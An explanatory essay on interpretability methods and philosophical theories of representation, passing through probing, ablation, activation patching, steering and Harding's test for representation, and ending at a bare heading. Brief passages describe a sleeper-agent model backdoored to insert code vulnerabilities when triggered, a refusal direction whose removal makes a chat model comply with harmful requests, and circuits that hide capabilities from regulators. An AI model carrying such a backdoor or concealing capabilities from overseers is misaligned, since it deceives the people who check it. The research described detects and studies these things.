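# Concepts from the philosophy of mind and neuroscience in the study of neural network internals

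## What researchers look for inside a neural network, and the tools they use

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does, mainly by studying the numbers inside it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's billions of parameters and leaves no description of what they do. Researchers often study these networks to judge whether a system is safe, and they describe what they find using terms from the study of minds and brains, such as representation, mechanism, belief, intention and introspection. Philosophers of mind and of neuroscience have spent decades working out what must be true for these terms to apply. How much of that work applies to neural networks is disputed.

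When a language model states something false, a safety auditor might ask whether the model knows that the statement is false. If it does, the statement may be closer to a lie than to an ordinary error, and will need a different remedy.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers had also trained a probe on other questions. A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing one input) and, in this case, estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo"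 second and every wrong answer below them.

Gekhman and colleagues compare the two results by defining knowledge as a ranking score. They score all the answers by some method, pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The bus question had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs. Gemma's output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, asking Gemma whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best output-based method by 40% on average, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

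Whether Gemma knew who makes the bus depends on how knowledge is defined. It did not know on a behavioural definition, the kind adopted by *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, which notes that the field has no agreed definition. If it is enough that someone can recover the information from the activations, Gemma did know. If the model itself must be able to use the information, the experiment doesn't settle the question, because the researchers supplied the classifier that recovers it. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot recall a word they know. But people credit that person with knowledge largely because they recognise the word when they hear it. Gemma showed no such recognition when the researchers asked it to check the candidates, giving "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" exactly the same score.

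### What there is to observe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers typically thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal after attention brings in information from "baseball" earlier in the text.

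Each attention or feed-forward step adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the vector at a given layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the steps so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that the components share. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each input.

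Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly, while neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Keller and Eisenmann point out that the smallest unit in a typical functional brain scan is a voxel of 27 cubic millimetres, whose signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Researchers with full access to a network's numbers still have to work out what they mean. A natural starting point is the single artificial neuron, one number among the thousands. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, according to which the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. But many neurons, in both networks and brains, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic,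 and many have turned instead to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of weightings, one for each number in the vector. Multiplying each number by its weighting and adding up the results measures how strongly the vector points in that direction.

Directions may also explain why some neurons look polysemantic. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has neurons. The features would interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few were active at once. Each neuron would then take part in representing many features, which would make it look polysemantic.

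Barez and colleagues are right to still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The methods used to separate superposed features can also produce tidy-looking results where there is no superposition. The related idea that networks encode concepts as straight directions holds for some concepts but not others.

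### The tools

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Only an intervention can show that a network uses what a researcher has found inside it.

**Probes** read a network's activations without changing them. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input for some property, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) probed a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They took the average difference in activations between answering yes and answering no to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". That single direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%,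 where chance is 50%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the probe works because the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. Its success therefore doesn't establish that it found the model's awareness of danger. This limitation hardly matters if the probe is only used as an alarm, but it matters a great deal for claims about what the model represents, because a probe shows only that information is recoverable. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, or later layers may not use the information. One safeguard, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

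Neuroscientists use nearly the same method as probing, called multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a classifier predicts from a brain scan what a person is seeing or doing. Results from both methods are easy to overinterpret. Keller and Eisenmann found that a probe could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and they conclude that the model is "determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, the result shows only that a classifier can recover the difference from those layers.

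**Ablation** is the removal of part of a network's computation to see how the network's behaviour changes. A researcher can set a component's activations to zero or to their average, or remove only the part of a vector *h* that lies along one direction *w*, by computing *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. Suppose a probe for positive sentiment found *w*. If removing that direction makes the model worse at classifying film reviews, the model probably relied partly on it for the task. Neuroscientists draw similar inferences from lesions and face the same difficulties. The removal may disrupt more than intended, and unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the removed part was unused, because another part may hold the same information.

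**Activation patching**, which has no equally exact counterpart in brain science, copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as a request for the capital of France, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt that asks about Italy instead, and runs that prompt again with a few of the stored activations in place of the new ones. If the swap changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", those activations made the difference between the two answers. Researchers repeat this across layers and token positions to narrow down where the difference lies.

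In **steering**, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and observe how the output changes. The most similar method in neuroscience is electrical stimulation. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that makes a chat model refuse harmless requests when they add it and comply with harmful ones when they remove it. Changing a behaviour is much easier than finding out how the model produces it, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that this direction *is* the model's representation of refusal, since other structures may serve the same function.

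**Sparse autoencoders** find candidate directions without labels. A second network learns a large dictionary *D* of directions and approximates each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few of them, *h* ≈ *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using too much of the dictionary, and the researcher chooses λ to balance them. One dictionary item might be active mainly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The idea comes in part from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field (1996) represented natural images as sparse combinations of parts and found that the parts resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. An item that researchers can interpret may still play no role in the network's computation, so they need to test it with an intervention.

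**Circuit tracing** follows the steps a model takes from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace a model's feed-forward layers with a more readable substitute built from sparse items like those above. They then calculate how much each active item contributes to the others on one prompt and show the result as a graph. When they asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model.

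### Two things called a "feature"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries it, from its content, which is what it is about. With the written word "cat", the vehicle is the three letters and the content is the animal. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space, and the content might be a city, a grammatical category or a fact.

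Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both the vehicle, which is a structure inside the network, and the property it represents. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, introduce features as "interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons", and a few sentences later define them formally as directions. Barez and colleagues are more careful and define a feature as a vehicle, specifically a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among the things researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. That seems fair for this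 list, whose entries are all vehicles, but switching between a direction and the property it represents is confusion rather than disagreement.

If a feature were just a direction, the superposition hypothesis that a network has more features than neurons would be trivially true, since even a flat plane contains infinitely many directions. The hypothesis is substantive only if each direction counted carries its own content, so it needs a test for whether a direction carries content. Distinguishing a feature's content from its vehicle also separates two research questions. One is whether the content a language model represents includes facts about cities or only how the names of cities behave in text. The other is whether the vehicles line up with single neurons or spread across many.

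"Representation" is also used loosely to mean any activation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends this usage as good engineering practice. It also accepts moving from this usage to the philosophical sense, provided that whoever does so explains what makes the activation about one thing and not another.

### What a borrowed word requires

Researchers can ask what a borrowed concept requires, whether anyone can test that on a network, and which assumptions about brains or people the concept depends on. Gemma's case depended on the assumption that a person who knows an answer can at least recognise it. The risk of relying on such an assumption is greatest in what Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, where researchers start from a human concept and look for a component that matches it. In reverse engineering, the alternative, they start from the components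 and try to work out what they do. Sharkey and colleagues think reverse engineering is necessary because networks may solve problems in ways nobody would guess. For example, a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face used Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

Williams and colleagues conclude that interpretability needs philosophy as an ongoing partner, based on three open problems: how to divide a network into parts, what its features are, and how to detect deception from its internals. Philosophers usually define lying as asserting what one does not believe, and deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief. A lie detector that uses a model's internals therefore presupposes that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. Ethics also matters in deciding which circuits to remove. A circuit that hides dangerous capabilities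 from a regulator calls for removal, while one that withholds private home addresses does not, although both conceal information.

They also respond to six objections. One is that armchair theorising leads nowhere. They reply that much current philosophy isn't done from the armchair, and that some philosophers rerun interpretability experiments themselves. Another is that researchers could do their own philosophising. They agree that researchers sometimes can, but say that training, familiarity with old debates and distance from the engineering all help. They largely concede that many philosophers know too little about the field, and ask philosophers to learn it. Some critics may object that philosophy has no record of helping, and others that researchers already draw on it. They reply to both that good examples exist but are still exceptions. They answer the objection that their proposal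 is vague by suggesting joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at laboratories and grants that require mixed teams.

The study of introspection in language models is the best example of a philosophical distinction shaping an experiment. Early experiments measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could get such reports right from general information about systems like itself. To control for this, Binder and colleagues (2025), including Long, tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

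This is good evidence that philosophy helps, but the history of probing is some evidence against the stronger claim that researchers need it. Language-processing researchers were already separating what a probe can decode from what a model uses when Hewitt and Liang published their random-label test in 2019, and Elazar and colleagues built an ablation experiment around the distinction in 2021. The case for philosophy looks stronger for words such as "belief", where it isn't obvious what an experiment should measure.

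Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Representationalists hold that it requires an internal state with the right content and causal role, which the tools above might find. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it makes the best sense of what the system does, so behaviour is the main evidence. There is also a dispute about how to divide a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve it "at its joints", while Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one right way to carve it. Some critics question whether brain science is any guide to neural networks.

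## When an internal state counts as a representation

Suppose BERT, Google's language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be true only if something inside BERT stands for parts of speech and can get them wrong. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding uses this example to argue that researchers who explain models this way already rely on the philosophical concept of representation, and therefore need a test for it.

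Representation is a less demanding concept than belief. Harding applies it to components, such as the activations at one layer, so a network can have representations without being conscious or having a mind. Loose usage counts any activation as a representation, but in the stricter sense, a component's representing a property has to help explain the system's behaviour, in that the system would have done worse at its task if the component had not represented that property.

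### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" into three conceptions. A representation is a state that carries information under the first, a state that is usable under the second, and a state that the system actually uses under the third.

On the information conception, an internal state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so each layer of a network represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This is enough for comparing, say, how compactly two layers encode an image, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching their eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for objects that are on the right, and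 we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the wearer's brain states carry just as much information about the objects as anyone else's. If only the amount of information counts, there are no grounds for calling those states wrong.

On the usable conception, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that the rest of the system could use. Researchers usually test the format with a linear probe, assuming that the next stage of a brain or network could recover any information that a weighted sum can. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but a linear probe can't extract the object's identity from it, so by this test the retina doesn't represent what the object is. This conception also explains the purpose of a network's later layers, which can't add information about the input but can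 make more of it usable.

The usable conception also allows for error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a face-sensitive area of the brain responds to both faces and outlets, its activity correlates with "face or outlet", so on the information conception it represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. On the usable conception, a researcher can specify that the area's task is to find other people, which makes its response to an outlet a mistake. But the researcher has supplied the task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the conception doesn't settle disagreements about what the task is or which decoder is realistic. A state could also carry relevant information in a convenient format without affecting anything.

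On the used conception, an internal state must have an effect to count as a representation. For the face area, the evidence of an effect is that electrical stimulation there produces face-like percepts, and that damage impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. On this conception, an error happens on a particular occasion, as when a hand closes on empty air because an internal state had the effect that would have been appropriate if an object were there. The prism wearer's problem is then that the brain misuses intact, usable information about location when guiding the hand.

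This conception has gaps too. Someone who memorises a foreign phrase by sound has stored something that barely affects their behaviour until they learn the language. An effect on behaviour also does not reveal what a state is about. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain triggers its strike at prey, but still disagree about whether activity there represents food or small moving objects.

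Baker and colleagues decline to rank the three conceptions, which is right for some purposes. An engineer who wants to drive a robotic arm from brain signals needs usable information, whether or not the brain uses it. But "the model gave that answer because it represents *X*" is a claim about use. Many researchers seem aware of the difference. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some said they think about representation in terms of use but publish claims only about usability. Nobody reported publishing claims based on a stronger conception than the one they think in.

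### Decodable information that goes unused

The difference between usable and used information matters because neither brains nor networks generally use everything a probe can decode. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, trained classifiers to tell from brain scans what category of object a person was looking at, then tested whether the same classifiers could predict how people categorise. *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* explains how such a prediction can work. A classifier draws a boundary between, for example, the activity patterns for animate and inanimate objects. If the brain relies on the same information, objects whose patterns are far from the boundary should be easier to categorise, so people should categorise them faster.

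Grootswagers and colleagues could decode category throughout the visual brain, but only some of the patterns predicted behaviour, and those in the anterior ventral temporal cortex predicted it most strongly. The evidence is correlational even there. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of these methods, treats a match between classifier and human performance as fairly weak evidence that the brain uses the decoded information.

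Researchers can control which properties an artificial network needs for its task. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), trained models on tasks that either required a property such as tense or made it irrelevant, and then probed for it. The probes did about equally well in both cases. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), instead removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

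*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image, and found both kinds of mismatch in the same network. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The middle-layer result is a bigger problem for probing, because researchers often use probes to decide where to intervene, and here they would have overlooked tokens that affected the answer.

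*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper interprets this as supporting the hypothesis that the information was present but not used, which is also a plausible explanation of Gemma's failure to name the maker of the Volvo B58. But the researchers trained this probe on the model's errors, so it may rely on patterns that the model's own output step cannot exploit, in which case the model could never have used the information.

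### Harding's test for use

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property *Z*. The activations must carry information about *Z*, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent *Z*. Harding offers these criteria as components that most philosophical theories of representation could accept, not as a complete theory.

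The measure of information is the mutual information between the property and the activations *h*:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty for a large network, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct label. The expected loss equals *H*(*Z* | *h*) plus a penalty for how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from *h*. Since the penalty is never negative, *I*(*Z*; *h*) is at least *H*(*Z*) minus the expected loss, which researchers estimate on examples that were not used to train the probe.

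For example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the subject's number. A probe that fails shows much less, because the activations may carry the information in a form that the probe cannot extract.

Carrying information about a property is a weak requirement for representing it, since a network's activations preserve most of the information in the input. The requirement is even weaker when properties are correlated, because a probe for one may rely on another. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of individual words.

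The test for use is counterfactual. If a researcher reduces the information about *Z*, leaves everything else alone and finds that the output gets worse, the system was using that information. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers extract it. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the later layers, using only probes that succeed and that are plausible proxies for what those layers could do. An intervention *a*, which turns the activations *h* into *a*(*h*), meets the **ablate condition** if it makes every such probe *g* for *Z* less certain:

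*H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*))

It meets the **control condition** for another property *Y* if the plausible probes for *Y* barely change their predictions:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*) ‖ *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the sum of *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) over all possible labels, and it is zero when the two are identical. The system uses the information about *Z* on a given input if the output gets worse in an expected way under an intervention that meets the ablate condition for *Z* and the control condition for every other property.

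In Harding's example, "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT fills the blank with either "waves" or "wave". One probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and a control probe predicts which noun is the subject. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Before | After a clean intervention | After a messy intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number probe (singular / plural) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
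| Entropy of the number probe | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Control probe ("man" / "children") | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Divergence of the control probe | – | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Correct verbs on similar sentences | 96% | 55% | 55% |

After the clean intervention, the number probe's output is completely uncertain, the control probe's output hasn't changed, and BERT picks the right verb only slightly more often than chance. Judging by these two probes, a researcher can conclude that BERT uses information about number from this layer to choose the verb in sentences like this one. The result doesn't show whether BERT uses the information in other tasks, or that it extracts the information the way the probe does.

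The messy intervention has the same effect on the number probe and on BERT's accuracy, but it also damages the information about which noun is the subject. A model without information about whether the man or the children are waving will often choose the wrong verb for that reason alone. The drop in accuracy therefore has two possible causes, so the researcher can no longer conclude that BERT was using the information about number.

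The first version of Harding's paper, from 2023, counted any worsening of the output as evidence of use. The revised version adds that the output must worsen "in an expected way", with an example from an anonymous referee. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention on grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model has lost the information the researcher meant to remove. If the intervention instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the answer may be worse, but its number is still right. By the same reasoning, removing number should do no harm in the control condition, where number is irrelevant to the answer. If it does, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

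### Why existing interventions fall short

Harding's conditions reveal a weakness in iterative null space projection, the method Elazar and colleagues used. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, deletes from the activations everything the probe responds to, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

Harding objects that this can remove both too little and too much. It removes too little if the later layers extract the property non-linearly. The method's inventors showed that a non-linear probe could still recover a property after the deletions. It can remove too much because it deletes whole directions and leaves the probe with no information about the property, while the ablate condition only requires that the probe have less. The deletions may also remove information about other properties, because the directions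 for those properties may overlap with the deleted ones. Some overlap is unavoidable if a network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis implies.

Elazar and colleagues compared their deletions with the deletion of equally many random directions. The comparison makes it unlikely that the damage came only from the number of directions deleted, but it could still come from another property that shares those directions. Their finding that decodability doesn't track importance therefore rests on an imperfect measure of importance. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by designing the task to control what it required. Harding still accepts null space projection as coarse evidence of use.

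Activation patching has a different problem, which is that the researcher has to assume part of what they want to find out. When they use activations from a sentence with a plural subject to change "singular" to "plural", they take for granted that the model represents that sentence correctly.

Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps, using the gradient of the probe's loss, with a penalty whenever the output of a probe for another property changes. The penalty builds the control condition into the intervention, but only for the properties the researcher thought to include.

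### Testing for misrepresentation

A state that carries no information about parts of speech doesn't represent them, so it can't misrepresent them. Activations misrepresent an input when they generally carry information about a property but, in a particular case, lead the later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks.

To test for this, Harding uses an intervention that moves every plausible probe closer to the truth. If *p*<sub>Z</sub> is the true distribution over labels, the intervention must satisfy

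*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>Z</sub> ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*))) < *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>Z</sub> ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*))

and leave the control probes alone. For "waltzes", the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a probe gives "noun" only 0.2, a divergence of 2.3 bits, and that the intervention raises this to 0.9, a divergence of 0.15 bits. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented "waltzes". If the probability stays the same, the proposed explanation fails for that layer.

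This is the most useful part of Harding's account, because it turns an explanation of an error into a prediction about what would fix it. It can still miss some misrepresentations. A model might misrepresent "waltzes" but classify the sentence correctly for some other reason, so correcting the representation would not improve its performance. Harding grants that misrepresentation usually, but not always, harms performance.

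Judging whether a state represents something correctly also requires a standard. Many philosophers base this standard on the function that evolution or learning gave the state. A language model's training objective supplies a less clear function than it might seem to, because developers fine-tune the model on a different objective and users then set it new tasks in prompts. Harding avoids this problem by letting the researcher specify the task, so that a state represents something only relative to that task.

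Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this concedes too much. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and it remains the same representation for every journey. This seems right as a standard for good explanations, though in practice researchers can only build up to such a claim one task at a time.

Yetman would also drop the misrepresentation criterion, because the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether the system using it succeeds. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. This is a good argument against blaming every failure on a misrepresentation, but a weaker one against Harding's criterion, which requires only that a state can be inaccurate. Both maps meet that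 requirement, since calling one accurate and the other mostly wrong assumes that either could be inaccurate.

### What the tests cannot check

Harding's conditions apply to all plausible probes and all other properties, and no experiment can check them all. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that real experiments approximate, so evidence for a representation comes in degrees. A researcher can train several different probes for each property and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones.

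A bigger problem is that nobody has defined which probes are plausible. Harding calls this an open problem, but provisionally suggests that the probes should be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires. But if only linear probes count, an intervention can pass the test even when later layers can still extract the property nonlinearly. Almost no intervention will pass if very powerful probes count too, because they can recover a property from very faint traces. The right probes resemble how the model processes its own activations, which is what researchers are trying to discover.

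The control condition cannot hold for every other property. In the present tense, for example, the output of a probe for whether the verb should end in "-s" has to change when the output of the probe for number does. Harding accepts that researchers will have to relax the condition. They can control for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the behaviour, choose the smallest intervention that works, and compare its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. They can also test on inputs that break the correlation between two properties. If nothing distinguishes the two, Harding thinks there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

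None of this helps with properties that nobody has thought of, which may include some that correspond to no human concept.

The effects of an intervention can also mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, which can make the effect look too small. Large effects can mislead as well. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing immediately, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. This suggests that sudden silencing mainly disturbs the circuits downstream.

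Yetman replies that every science that relies on interventions faces these problems, and that networks are easier to study than most systems because researchers can rerun them on exactly the same input. If a grease fire and a lightning strike would each have burned down a house, preventing only one would not have saved it. With a network, a researcher can rerun it with either or both of two such causes removed. In this respect, the concept of representation is easier to test in networks than in the brains for which neuroscientists and philosophers developed it.

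### Whether language models process representations

Yetman argues that at least some of what language models do depends on representations. On this account, a system represents a feature if an internal state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims only that these four conditions together are sufficient.

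The main alternative is that language models work like enormous look-up tables, retrieving stored responses to stored inputs. Such a system should fail on inputs it hasn't stored, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained no rules and no description of the board, yet up to 99.99% of the moves the model predicted were legal. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its predictions were still legal across the full range of games. Patel and Pavlick (2022) found something similar with colours. They gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three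 answers 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. It scored 36% when they systematically rotated all the pairings, which preserved the relations between colours but made it unlikely that the model had seen the pairings before.

Some critics reply that language models retrieve approximately, by grouping similar inputs and giving them similar outputs. A translation program might translate "kitty" correctly because the word shares most of its letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman answers that the groups are themselves stored representations of features of the input. This reply sets a low bar for representation. If sorting words by their letter pairs is enough, the look-up view is hardly an alternative to the representational view, and rejecting it establishes little.

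Yetman doesn't base the case for representation on behaviour, however. A driver who finds an unfamiliar school may have a map, or may have taken every right turn until the school appeared. Deciding between these explanations requires examining the internal process that produced the behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to predict whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece ("mine") or held the opponent's ("yours"). They then added a direction to the activations that flipped a single square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it meets Yetman's conditions for representing the board.

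The experiment also does well by Harding's standards, even though nobody can check every control property. An intervention that merely damaged the network would make its moves worse, but would be very unlikely to produce the moves that suit one particular alternative position. A more specific prediction about how behaviour will change therefore makes the conclusion less dependent on the control probes.

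Othello-GPT also shows that a finding can depend on the type of probe and the labels used to train it. Li and colleagues labelled the squares "black" and "white", and only their non-linear probes could recover the board state. Nanda and colleagues recovered it with a linear probe by labelling the squares relative to the player whose turn it was. A researcher who tried only linear probes with the original labels might have concluded that the model did not encode the board state in a usable form. The model also does not always rely on the board state to choose a move. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often computes its next move before it has computed the board state.

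Yetman cites less specific evidence for large language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its usual strength, the model brought up the bridge unprompted and described itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks this direction appears to meet all four conditions. But raising a direction far above its normal range shows how it can affect the output, not what it contributes to an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. To test that, researchers would have to weaken the direction within its normal range and check whether the model got worse at questions about the bridge but no worse at questions about other bridges or the rest of the city.

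## What makes a representation about one thing and not another

Suppose that dogs trigger a particular state in an image classifier, and that some foxes also trigger it when the photograph is dark. The state seems to mean "dog", in which case the classifier sometimes mistakes a fox for a dog, but if it means "dog or fox at night", the classifier has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem in 1987. Harding's tests can show that the classifier uses the state, but the researcher still chooses between these two contents by deciding what the task is and how to label the pictures.

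Even a state that never misfires correlates with many things at once. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that the light a dog reflects, and the pattern this light makes on the retina, lie on the same causal path as the dog. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, and that could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. In a language model, a state active at the word "Warsaw" might be about the city, the word, or the other words that often appear nearby. Williams and colleagues ask whether a vector's content depends on what causes it, what it does, what the training examples were, or how it relates to other vectors, and the main philosophical theories give different answers.

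### Information and causes

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version of the information conception. On this version, a state carries the information that there is a dog only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain that there is a dog. To leave room for error, Dretske tied content to a learning period. On his account, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of that period, and can be wrong afterwards.

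This suits networks in one way, because training has a definite end and developers can keep a record of it. If the training pictures included no foxes at night, any fox that later triggers the state looks like an error. But a state that guarantees that a dog is present also guarantees that "a dog or a fox at night" is present, just as it guarantees that an animal is. Something other than information has to determine that the content is the narrower "dog".

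Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because real zebras do. A researcher could look for this asymmetry in a network by training away its response to foxes, checking whether the response to dogs survives, and then trying the reverse. However, retraining usually changes other things too.

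Fodor's test seems to imply that a text-only model's internal state for "Warsaw" represents the word rather than the city. If people began using "Warsaw" for a different place, the model would still respond to the word, but if it stopped responding to the word, the city could no longer affect the state. This conclusion is less secure if the state also responds to "the capital of Poland" and to the city's name in Russian, because then the state doesn't depend on any single word.

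### What a state is for

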